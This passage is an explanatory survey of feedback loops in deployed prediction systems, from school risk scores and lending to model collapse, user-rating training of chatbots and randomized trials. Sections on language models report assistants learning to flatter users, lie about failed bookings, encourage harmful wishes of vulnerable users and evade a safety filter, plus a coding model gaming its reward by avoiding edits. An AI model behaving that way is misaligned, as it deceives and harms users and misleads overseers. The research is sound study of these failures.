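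The scores ranked students well. About 97 per cent of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70 per cent of those at high risk. But the scores consistently underestimated the chance of graduating. The gap is probably too large to be explained by the warnings working, although a successful system would also produce underestimates, because some of the students it flagged would get help and graduate. Among groups of students who graduated 80 per cent of the time, white students had scores of around 35 per cent and non-white students around 60. Help from schools could explain the 45-point gap for white students only if being labelled helped students well below the cut-off far more than those near it.

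The state fitted new models every year, so the label's effects could in principle feed into later predictions. The loop would be slow because the state has to wait for students to finish school. The 2020–21 model for eighth-graders used the cohorts of 2011–12 to 2015–16, and scores are available for only the last three. If the label really added 4.8 points for students in those three cohorts, it would have raised their group's average in the training data by about 3 points. That would remove the high-risk label only from students within about 3 points of the cut-off. If they then lost the help and graduated less often, a later model would flag them again.

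The state could have reduced this problem by recording which students received help and including that in the model. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically collected data on what schools did in response to the scores.

Errors in individual scores might also do less damage than expected. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. Of the 11 per cent of students that the full model rated most at risk, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent for the simpler model. Perdomo and colleagues argue that helping either group would raise the state's graduation rate by about the same amount, although the simpler model overlooks struggling students in good schools.

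### Loans that nobody made

A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Ensign and colleagues point out that employers have the same problem with people they don't hire, and courts with prisoners they don't release. Patrols in the urn model occasionally return to a neglected area, whereas a bank with a fixed cut-off may never lend to some groups.

A lender that learns only from its own loans is more likely to correct some mistakes than others. Suppose a bank makes 50 trial loans to each new group of customers and continues only if at least 90 per cent repay. If the true repayment rate is 92 per cent in every group, about one group in five will fall short by bad luck, and the bank will stop lending to it. A group that does well by luck keeps borrowing, so later repayments correct the estimate. The bank's forecasts for its current customers become accurate, but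 it continues to refuse the groups that fell short. Refitting the model doesn't make these mistakes larger, but it can't correct them either, because the refused groups produce no new repayment data.

Missing outcomes can also make a model too optimistic. Suppose 1,000 applicants have little credit history. A tenth of them have a guarantor and would repay 95 per cent of the time, while the rest would repay 75 per cent of the time. If loan officers accept only those with a guarantor, but the bank's data don't include guarantors, a model trained on those loans will predict 95 per cent repayment for all 1,000, when the true figure is 77 per cent. The bank will discover the error only if it acts on the model and more borrowers default than predicted.

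If a bank charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, an error in its risk model can grow each time the model is refitted. Suppose 5 per cent of a group would default at the lowest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds enough interest to raise the default rate by half a point. Repeated refitting then raises the forecast from 5 to 10 per cent. At that point the forecast matches the actual default rate, but the higher interest causes half of the defaults.

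Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank could avoid this by predicting default separately for each interest rate. They consider it harder to deal with customers who change their payment patterns to get a better score, since those patterns may then no longer predict default as they did before. Predicting by interest rate also does nothing about refused applicants. Ensign and colleagues' method of reweighting the records would help only if the bank sometimes lent to people it would normally refuse.

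These lending examples show the direction of the errors, but not how large they are at real banks. To measure their size, a researcher would need to know how refused applicants would have repaid, which a bank's own loan records can't show.

### What researchers have seen in live use

None of these studies followed a deployed model through successive refits and saw its error grow. New York's marijuana arrests are the clearest real-world evidence that decisions shape the recorded data, but a change in police strategy caused them, not a model. Estimates of the effects of deployed predictions in Los Angeles and Wisconsin suggest that the predictions helped prevent the outcomes they forecast. Crime fell where the algorithm sent patrols, and students labelled high-risk may have graduated more often.

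The self-reinforcing loops in policing, medicine and lending remain inferences, some better supported than others. A refused applicant certainly leaves no repayment record, so the bank's own data can't correct a wrongful refusal. Whether patrols create a runaway loop depends on how much of a police force's data comes from its own patrols, and whether withholding radiotherapy harms patients depends on whether they would have benefited from it.

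## Language models trained on their own output or on users' reactions

Companies that build language models also retrain them often, and a few have published what changed from one version to the next. A model's behaviour can affect its successors in two ways. The text it writes may end up in their training data, or the company may record how users react to its answers and train the next version to get better reactions.

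### How rare content disappears

Suppose a collection of 100 sentences includes one about a rare bird. A model learns every frequency exactly and writes 100 new sentences, and the next model trains only on those. Each new sentence has a 1 per cent chance of mentioning the bird, so the chance that none does is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. If that happens, the next model gives the bird a probability of zero and no later model can bring it back. If at least one sentence does mention the bird, it can still disappear in a later round. The chance that it has disappeared is 53 per cent after two rounds, about 73 per cent after five and about 84 per cent after ten.

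The average number of mentions across many runs stays at one because the bird becomes common in a few runs and vanishes from the rest. Common subjects also drift, but more slowly. If two subjects start with 50 sentences each, one takes over the whole collection after about 140 rounds on average.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues use this argument in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) to explain what they call model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses rare content. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. They prove that if each generation fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

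A larger collection helps preserve a rare item only if it contains more mentions of it. A subject mentioned once in a billion sentences is as likely to vanish in the first round as one mentioned once in a hundred sentences, but a subject with 100 mentions in a very large collection has less than a one-in-a-million chance of vanishing within ten rounds. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) likewise finds that forgetting is slow in simple distributions when there are many samples.

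Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation of every passage, trained the next generation on those continuations, and repeated the process. Later generations predicted the original text less well, though they still learned part of the task. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

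Chance and the method of generating text both contributed to the decline in this experiment. The researchers used beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that such methods would make even a perfect model over-produce common text. Lowering a setting called temperature has a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model chose between two words with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, the rarer word's share would fall to 1.2 per cent after one round and 0.015 per cent after two. Producing more text would not prevent this, just as more data would not have stopped the decline on the sixty-seat flight.

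A model that is too simple can distort the data without causing a continuing decline. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of fitting one bell curve to data with two peaks. Without sampling noise or training errors, the distortion occurs only once, because the next model can match the single bell curve exactly. The continuing decline comes from treating generated text as a fresh sample of human writing, even though the previous model has left out some material by chance and favored common words.

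### Keeping the old text

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that developers are more likely to add generated text to their old data than to replace the old data with it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger models. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. Error on the original kind of story rose from round to round when each new model trained only on the latest stories, but stayed the same or fell when it trained on the old and new stories together.

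Keeping the old stories also gave later models more data, so the researchers ran another test in which the amount of text grew but all of it came from the latest model. The error still rose, though more slowly.

They also prove that the same pattern holds for linear regression. The table shows how the error grows relative to the first model, which is trained on real data and has its error set to 1. The middle column is approximate.

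| Models trained in sequence | Only the latest batch | Growing amounts of generated data only | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

When all the data are kept, the batch added in round i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise adds 1/i² times the first model's squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the squared error ends up about 64 per cent higher than the first model's. The same sum limited the random drift of the protection level on flights whose low fare was exactly half the high one, where the revenue manager averaged all past counts.

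*Collapse or Thrive* confirms that replacing all the real data causes collapse in three other tests, including one that involved fine-tuning language models. But when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on photographs of faces, the error rose slowly even though they kept all the data. The generated faces still varied in broad features such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

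### Adding new human text

The models in these experiments trained on no new human text after the first round. Hardt analyses what happens when each round includes some. If a share s of the training text is new human writing and the latest model wrote the rest, each round multiplies the gap between the model's word probabilities and the human ones by 1 − s. With 10 per cent human text, the gap shrinks by 99 per cent after 44 rounds.

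The gap can still close if the share of human text shrinks over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink the gap toward zero, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on fall too quickly, and the gap never drops below half its original size.

The gap closes much more slowly if the developer also keeps all the earlier text. If each new batch is 10 per cent human, the gap after t rounds is proportional to t^(−0.1), so t must grow about a thousandfold to halve it. Keeping old data protects a model against random losses, but it also preserves the first model's mistakes.

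Hardt assumes that data is unlimited, which removes sampling noise, and that the model generates text according to its own probabilities. Under those assumptions, a model trained only on its own output never changes. This resembles the flight with demand equal to capacity, where the records confirmed any initial protection level. A model collapses only if something shifts it from its starting point, such as a limited sample or a generation method that favours common text.

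### What developers do with generated text

Training datasets have grown, which suggests that developers add text instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. The worst results in the experiments came from replacing all the data, which does not match this practice well.

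But a growing total amount of text doesn't guarantee enough new writing on every subject. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that languages with little available text may suffer earlier and more severely. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tries to forecast how likely a model is to lose most of its coverage of a rare category within a given number of training rounds.

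Developers can also choose which generated text to reuse. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small model tried to solve planning problems and a program identified the correct plans. The next model trained on those plans and the correct ones from earlier rounds. Within five generations, the number of problems solved more than doubled in every type of task, partly because simple plans from earlier models helped later models build longer ones. The program checked plans independently of the probabilities the model assigned to them, so it added information that the model's own text lacked.

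The same process can spread a fault if the selection favours the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit that grew over several versions of its models. After the company launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's answers. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of all answers but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward (a score that training tries to raise) meant to encourage a playful style. But in 76 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

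The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made such words more common, some of the resulting answers became training examples, and training on them made the words more common still. OpenAI found many of these examples in the training data for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but used the words more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company also added an instruction to its coding product to suppress the habit.

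This is better evidence of a loop in commercial training than the small experiments, because it covers several released versions. But OpenAI doesn't report training a version of GPT-5.5 without the reused examples, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from those examples and how much came directly from the reward.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a company trains an assistant on its users' ratings. They started with a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3. In each round, the assistant talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant to give more answers like the approved ones, then collected new ratings for the updated version.

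| Type of conversation | What earned approval | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Help with a booking | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A good short-term experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
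| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Training also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the first experiments, every user rewarded bad answers. The researchers then repeated the therapy conversations with only 2 per cent of users open to manipulation. The assistant learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving the others appropriate advice. It could do this because each conversation included some background on the user. If it had been unable to tell users apart, bad advice would have lost more approval than it gained.

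As a safeguard, the researchers mixed in examples from standard safety training, up to three quarters of the data, but this did little to reduce harmful behaviour. It did improve the assistant's scores on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training, and they showed no difference from the original model when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable.

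The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings. It worked less well in the booking conversations, where the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began raising doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather. The filter was less likely to flag this behaviour as harmful.

The assistant's training had both ingredients of the spiral-down. It treated approval as a measure of how good an answer was, ignoring the assistant's influence on what users knew and did, and each round used users' ratings of the latest version. Unlike the airline's revenue, which fell as its system deteriorated, the assistant's approval rose, so a developer who watched only the ratings would have seen steady improvement.

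No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues call the setup for risky actions unrealistic. The experiments don't measure how common vulnerable users are, since the researchers designed these users to reward bad answers, but they show that an assistant can learn to give such answers even when only a small minority of users reward them, if it can recognise those users.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

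On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It had trained the update partly on users' ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday.

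OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. But the update also changed the use of memory and newer data, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings.

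The checks before release mostly looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers found its behaviour "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' response.

OpenAI's account describes a single bad update. The ratings used to train it came from ChatGPT's users, so the product's earlier answers had helped to shape them. But the company doesn't report training another version on reactions to the flattering one. Doing so could have made the problem worse, since the trial suggests that many users would have rated the new answers highly. OpenAI had mistakenly relied on users' approval, but it withdrew the model before further rounds of training could compound the error.

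### Products retrained on live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, repeats the cycle several times a day. Its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests daily. Cursor releases a version of the model, records which suggestions programmers accept, and uses the results for the next training step, all within about two hours (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post from September 2025).

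In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing scores zero. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, showing it earns

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so the model should show it only if p is above one quarter. The retrained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Together, these figures imply that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to reject fewer.

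The method avoids the revenue manager's mistake because it scores each action by the reaction to it. It needs fresh data after every update because its calculation is valid only for suggestions from the model's current version. It can still go wrong if the reward or the records omit something important.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release a retrained version of Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, as often as every five hours. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing formatted requests called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so on tasks where Composer was likely to fail, ordinary attempts received a negative reward but attempts with an invalid call received none. Training therefore made invalid calls more likely on hard tasks. Cursor fixed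 this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, so it avoided a penalty by writing no code. Some questions are useful, but this reward did nothing to discourage Composer from asking too many. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of editing falls steeply if nobody intervenes. Cursor noticed the change by tracking how often Composer edited code, then adjusted the reward, which stabilised the rate.

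This is close to a spiral-down in a live product. The reward didn't penalise the model for avoiding work, and Cursor kept retraining it on the resulting behaviour. But the company caught the problem early and doesn't say how much worse the product became. In a later trial, retraining improved Composer overall. Programmers kept 2.28 per cent more of its edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

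Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because people who need working code will complain. That is plausible for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works, but less so for users like those in Williams and colleagues' experiments, who couldn't see that a booking had failed or who welcomed harmful advice.

People use Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for company and entertainment. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, eight of them developed after the public launch in July 2024. Meta trained each new version partly on conversations with earlier ones and compared it with the existing version in a week-long randomised trial. Seven of the eight increased engagement. Training on prompts from the latest version's conversations increased the depth of engagement by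 10.6 per cent compared with using older prompts.

Version 12 was the exception, with the depth of engagement falling by 2.9 per cent in the live trial. Meta trained its models with the help of a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. On users' conversations, the reward model rated version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. Training had reinforced answers that the reward model overrated, because its predictions were unreliable for the unusual answers that version 12 produced. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65 per cent as a warning, and engagement rose again with the next three versions.

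Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12. Version 11 was one of the most successful in the trials, so engagement alone gave Meta no reason to correct this until version 12 did badly. Meta then changed the mix of training data and its instructions to the people who rated answers, and emoji use fell.

In a more direct loop, the model repeated stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown". Nie and colleagues found that it tended to copy unwanted patterns from its prompts, which included earlier parts of the conversation. Meta removed many of these phrases from the training data and prompts, and their use in live conversations fell by 60 per cent.

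The trials could catch version 12 because they measured real engagement instead of the reward model's prediction. But they would count a version as a success if it kept people talking in ways that harmed them. Meta checks separately for unsafe answers, but Williams and colleagues' results suggest that general tests can miss behaviour aimed at a small group of users.

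## Experiments that deliberately vary a system's decisions

Meta's weekly trials tested whether each new version of its chatbot did better than the last. A company can also use a trial to measure how much its system's decisions change the data the system learns from. To do this, it has to make some of those decisions at random.

### Closing the low fare on one flight in ten

Suppose an airline's seat control has spiralled down, so that the 100 fare stays open until departure on every flight. Each flight has 100 seats and sells 20 tickets at 400 and 70 at 100. Some of the 70 low-fare customers are flexible and would pay 400 if they had to, but the ordinary records don't show how many. The airline therefore picks one flight in ten at random and sells only the 400 fare on it. The table gives the results for two possible markets.

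| Customers on each flight | Sales, low fare open | Sales, low fare closed | Revenue, open | Revenue, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 high-fare only, 30 flexible, 40 low-fare only | 20 at 400, 70 at 100 | 50 at 400 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| 20 high-fare only, 10 flexible, 60 low-fare only | 20 at 400, 70 at 100 | 30 at 400 | 15,000 | 12,000 |

The two markets produce identical records while the low fare is open, but the airline should close that fare in the first market and keep it open in the second. Closing it earns the airline more if over a quarter of the people who buy the low fare would pay 400 instead.

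If high-fare sales vary between flights with a standard deviation of 10, a trial that closes the low fare on ten of 100 flights can estimate the number of flexible customers with a standard error of about 3.3, which is enough to tell 30 from 10. In the first market, the ten closures earn an extra 50,000, and the airline can then raise its revenue by a third by closing the low fare permanently. In the second, they cost 30,000 in lost sales, or 2 per cent of revenue.

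The airline needs the lottery because staff would otherwise choose unusual flights. Suppose that, in the second market, they closed the low fare only before public holidays, when 40 people want the high fare whatever else is on sale, instead of the usual 20. They would sell 50 tickets at 400 and mistake the second market for the first.

Random closures let the airline measure how much its own decision changes its high-fare record, by comparing the 30 high-fare tickets recorded on closed flights with the 10 on open ones. The closed flights also supply records free of that influence. These records include everybody willing to pay 400, however few seats the current forecast would protect, so a forecast fitted to them alone would not spiral down.

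### Weighting records by known probabilities

The airline may not want to close the low fare equally often on every flight. Suppose half its flights are busy, with 60 customers each willing to pay 400, and half are quiet, with 30. The airline closes the low fare on a random half of the busy flights and a random tenth of the quiet ones. Out of 200 flights, it closes the low fare on 50 busy flights and 10 quiet ones, and high-fare sales on those 60 flights average 55. If it closed the low fare on all 200 flights, high-fare sales would average 45.

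The airline can correct this by dividing each count by the probability of closing the low fare on that flight. Each busy closure then counts twice and each quiet one ten times:

(50 × 60 × 2 + 10 × 30 × 10) / 200 = 45.

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) applies the same idea to systems that recommend films or products and retrain on users' ratings. Such a system mostly collects ratings for items it already expected people to like. Its operator knows the probability of each recommendation, because the system's software sets it, and can give more weight to ratings of items that were unlikely to be recommended.

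The basic method requires every option to have some chance of being chosen. If the airline never closes the low fare on quiet flights, weighting can't supply the missing counts. Closing it on only one quiet flight in a hundred gives each of those flights a weight of 100, so a single unusual flight can distort the estimate. Recommendation systems often break this condition by not recommending the same item to a user twice. Krauth and colleagues instead use the user's rating of that item from another time, which assumes that tastes don't change.

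In one of their simulations, the mean squared error of predicted ratings was 2.00 without a correction, 1.90 with the best earlier method and 1.82 with their method. In other simulations, a model trained on ratings of randomly chosen items usually did better than their method, so weighting recovered only part of the benefit of random data.

Growing similarity between the items a system recommends to different people does not prove that a feedback loop is the cause, though researchers often blame one. Krauth and colleagues found that a loop had this effect in one simulated setting, where their correction made users' recommendations more varied. In another setting, both the correction and the random data made recommendations more alike than the uncorrected loop did.

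### When both halves of a trial share their data

Companies usually test a new algorithm with an A/B test, which gives two random groups of users different versions and compares the results. Suppose a video platform wants to test exploration, meaning that it shows people some new or obscure videos to find out who likes them. The group with exploration sees more videos that turn out to be dull. When that group discovers a good video, its viewing records go into a shared pool of training data, so both groups' models learn to recommend the video. The test therefore measures the downside of exploration but misses much of the benefit.

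Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this in a large trial that assigned whole countries to one of two algorithms. The new algorithm gave recently published items more prominence. In countries that kept the old algorithm, people engaged more with those items if their country's viewing before the trial had overlapped more with viewing in the countries that got the new one. Discoveries in the countries with the new algorithm had apparently influenced recommendations in the others.

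The simplest remedy is to train each algorithm only on data from its own users. This preserves the loop between an algorithm and its own later versions, which the company wants to measure, and removes the loop between the two algorithms. But each model then has less data. If one group contains 5 per cent of users and the other 95 per cent, the smaller group's model may do worse because of a shortage of data that would disappear after a full launch. Brennan and colleagues describe a solution in which the two groups are equal in size and everybody else is left out of the comparison.

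The company can also keep all the data and reweight it, as Si (2023) proposes in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*. Suppose half the users get a new formula, under which long videos make up 60 per cent of views, and the other half keep the old one, under which they make up 20 per cent. Long videos then make up 40 per cent of the pooled views, and the new formula accounts for three quarters of the long-video views and a third of the short-video views. To train the new formula's model, the company weights each record by the probability that it came from the new formula, divided by the share of users who got that formula. Long videos get a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and short ones 0.33/0.5 = 0.67, which restores the new formula's 60–40 mix. Si tested the method only in simulations, and Brennan and colleagues warn that these probabilities may be hard to estimate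 in practice.

### What a video platform gained from exploration

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports live trials by Google researchers on one of the largest short-video platforms. To keep the groups' data separate, the researchers randomly split the videos as well as the users and showed each group only its own videos. A video discovered by one group therefore could not spread to the other. Each group needed the same share of the videos as of the users. If 5 per cent of users explored the whole collection, they would barely change it, but if they explored only 5 per cent of the videos, the effect would resemble that of a full launch.

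The ordinary system filled every slot for one group, while the platform reserved some of the other group's slots for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it no longer qualified for the reserved slots and had to compete for the rest like any other video. The researchers counted only reactions after that point, so the results don't simply reflect the extra exposure.

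| Positive reactions after the help ended | Period | Increase in videos exceeding that number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 119% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 59% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 54% |

The ordinary system had been overlooking videos that could become extremely popular. Its records did not show this, because a video that nobody sees gets no reactions. The seven-day gap also widened over time, partly because creators whose videos received this help later made more successful ones.

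Su and colleagues ran a separate four-week trial to test whether viewers benefit from a larger choice of videos. They hid a random share of all videos from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time and with the share hidden. This is only indirect evidence for exploration, because hiding videos at random is not the reverse of discovering neglected ones. The satisfaction measure also relied on a model that predicts survey answers, so it could contain that model's errors.

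Another of their trials comes closer to testing retraining. The researchers collected data from one group with exploration and another without, and trained a separate model on each set. They then used both models in the same ordinary system, with no exploration, so that only the training data differed. The model trained on exploration data was less uncertain in its predictions and satisfied users more, and its advantage kept growing over three months.

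This is evidence from a live system that its usual decisions can leave it with worse training data. It doesn't show that the system's errors reinforced themselves, however, because the gap could have grown if one model kept improving and the other never got worse.

Exploration need not do much harm in the short term. In a six-week A/B test, Su and colleagues used a subtler method, ranking each video by a score drawn at random from the model's range of plausible scores, so videos with uncertain scores sometimes reached the top. Positive reactions to new videos rose by 1 to 3 per cent, and the number of satisfied users also rose. When the researchers split the videos as well as the users, about 5 per cent more videos passed 100 reactions within a week, a much smaller gain than the reserved slots produced.

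### How far a ranking changes clicks

Outsiders can run such experiments without a company's cooperation. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them. They wanted evidence relevant to the European Commission's case against Google, which the Commission fined 2.42 billion euros in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service.

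The extension chose an arrangement at random for each search and kept it if the user repeated the search. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a time for people to notice. The researchers collected 45,625 usable clicks from 85 participants over five months, almost all of them on Google.

Google's top result received 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place and 24 per cent when the extension moved it to second. Moving it to third cut its clicks by more than half. On searches where adverts or shopping boxes normally appeared, the top result lost 66 per cent of its clicks when those elements were present and the extension moved it to second.

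An engineer who treated clicks as a measure of relevance would therefore rate the same page 44 per cent lower after moving it down one place. In every arrangement the extension tried, the first result got the most clicks on average, so retraining on raw clicks could confirm several different rankings. But relevance mattered too, since Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the results that replaced it.

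Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited participants personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. However, the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place move in Britain. Position seems to matter less for adverts. *Performative Power* (2022) cites an earlier observational study in which the top advertising slot drew 21 per cent more clicks than the second. None of these figures measures how much a search engine's ranking changes when it retrains, which depends on how it uses clicks.

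### Detecting the effect with small changes

A full trial is awkward when many models feed into one another and nobody knows every route by which a prediction could come back. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, give the example of a search engine that features pages it considers newsworthy. Featured pages get more clicks, and the extra clicks make them look more newsworthy. Their test adds a little random noise to each prediction and checks whether the next prediction moves with it. If raising a prediction by one unit raises the next by β units, then

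β = covariance(next prediction, noise) / variance(noise).

Unlike Hardt's comparison of successive refits, this test works even if users' habits change in the meantime, because the noise can be correlated only by chance with anything else that affects the next prediction. But the test needs a lot of data. If predictions naturally vary with a standard deviation of 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, it takes 100,000 predictions to estimate β with a standard error of about 0.03.

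Wager and colleagues tested the method by adding artificial feedback to old records from a search-engine model, and they recovered the feedback's approximate shape. The model stayed fixed, so its predictions could affect later ones only through its inputs. Retraining would spread the effect of one prediction over many later ones, and this comparison could miss that effect.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a more forceful intervention. A lender, for example, would divide applicants into groups by income and ignore its model for a while. It would approve some groups and reject the others, then swap the decisions after a fixed number of applications. If approvals encourage similar people to apply, each group should grow while the lender is approving it. Growth that follows this schedule is unlikely to come from a general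 change in the economy.

The method worked well in simulations when the effect was strong and each period was long enough. It also detected feedback artificially added to real loan and water-quality data, but failed on credit-card data in which only 0.17 per cent of transactions were fraudulent. When there was no feedback, it raised a false alarm in up to 20 per cent of runs, which is high for a test set at the 1 per cent level.

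Gower-Winter and colleagues also tested two standard drift detectors. The first monitors prediction errors for increases, and it missed the feedback in every scenario, since a self-fulfilling loop can make errors fall. The second monitors the data themselves. It outperformed the new method when paired with a model that caused strong feedback, but it can't distinguish changes caused by the model from other changes.

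A detector that looks for changes in the data cannot detect a loop that has already settled, because the data have stopped changing. It would miss the loop at an airline that always keeps its low fare open, but closing that fare would still reveal the flexible customers.

### What a trial can cost and what it can miss

An experiment that gives users worse results can end early. During the Commission's investigation of Google, a test on Bing stopped after a week because users reacted to the poorer results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore kept their own changes small, so their figures probably understate how much traffic a search engine could redirect.

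In medicine, a random decision can injure somebody. On the hypothetical ward with an alarm, ignoring the alarm for ten randomly chosen high-risk patients would cause three extra emergencies on average. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example, random decisions would help patients instead. If the hospital restored treatment to ten randomly chosen patients with fast-growing tumours, two more of them would survive six months at the survival rates used earlier, and the hospital would start to discover its mistake. But doctors would not know this in advance, and might object to giving a burdensome treatment that they expected to fail.

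Similarly, a lender could get the missing repayment records by lending to a random sample of refused applicants, but some would take on debts they couldn't repay. The alternating method is harder to defend, because it would also reject people the lender thought would repay. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that such deliberate errors may be unethical. A lottery that gives two similar people different loans or prices may also be unfair, even if neither suffers serious harm.

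Short trials can miss slow effects. The benefit of exploration data was still growing after three months, so a week-long test would have understated it. Airline customers could also take months to learn that cheap seats have become scarce and start booking earlier. The government in Sargent's model makes a related mistake with surprise inflation.

Customers can also move between the two halves of a trial. In the first market in the table, suppose 10 of the 30 flexible customers switch to a flight with the low fare open when it is closed on theirs. The flight with the low fare closed then sells 40 high-fare tickets instead of 50, and the airline underestimates how many people would pay 400 if it closed the low fare everywhere. The airline could instead close the low fare on a whole route in randomly chosen weeks, but some customers would then wait for a cheaper week.

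In Fiig and colleagues' simulations, an airline gained much less from the repairs when it had a rival, even though the rival never changed its system. A real rival might respond when the airline closed its low fare, either by cutting its own fares to attract the customers turned away or by raising them because it faced less competition for cheap seats. It would probably not notice a trial on one flight in ten, so the trial would measure sell-up only at the rival's current fares. To learn how rivals respond, the airline would have to close the low fare on whole routes long enough for rivals to change their prices.
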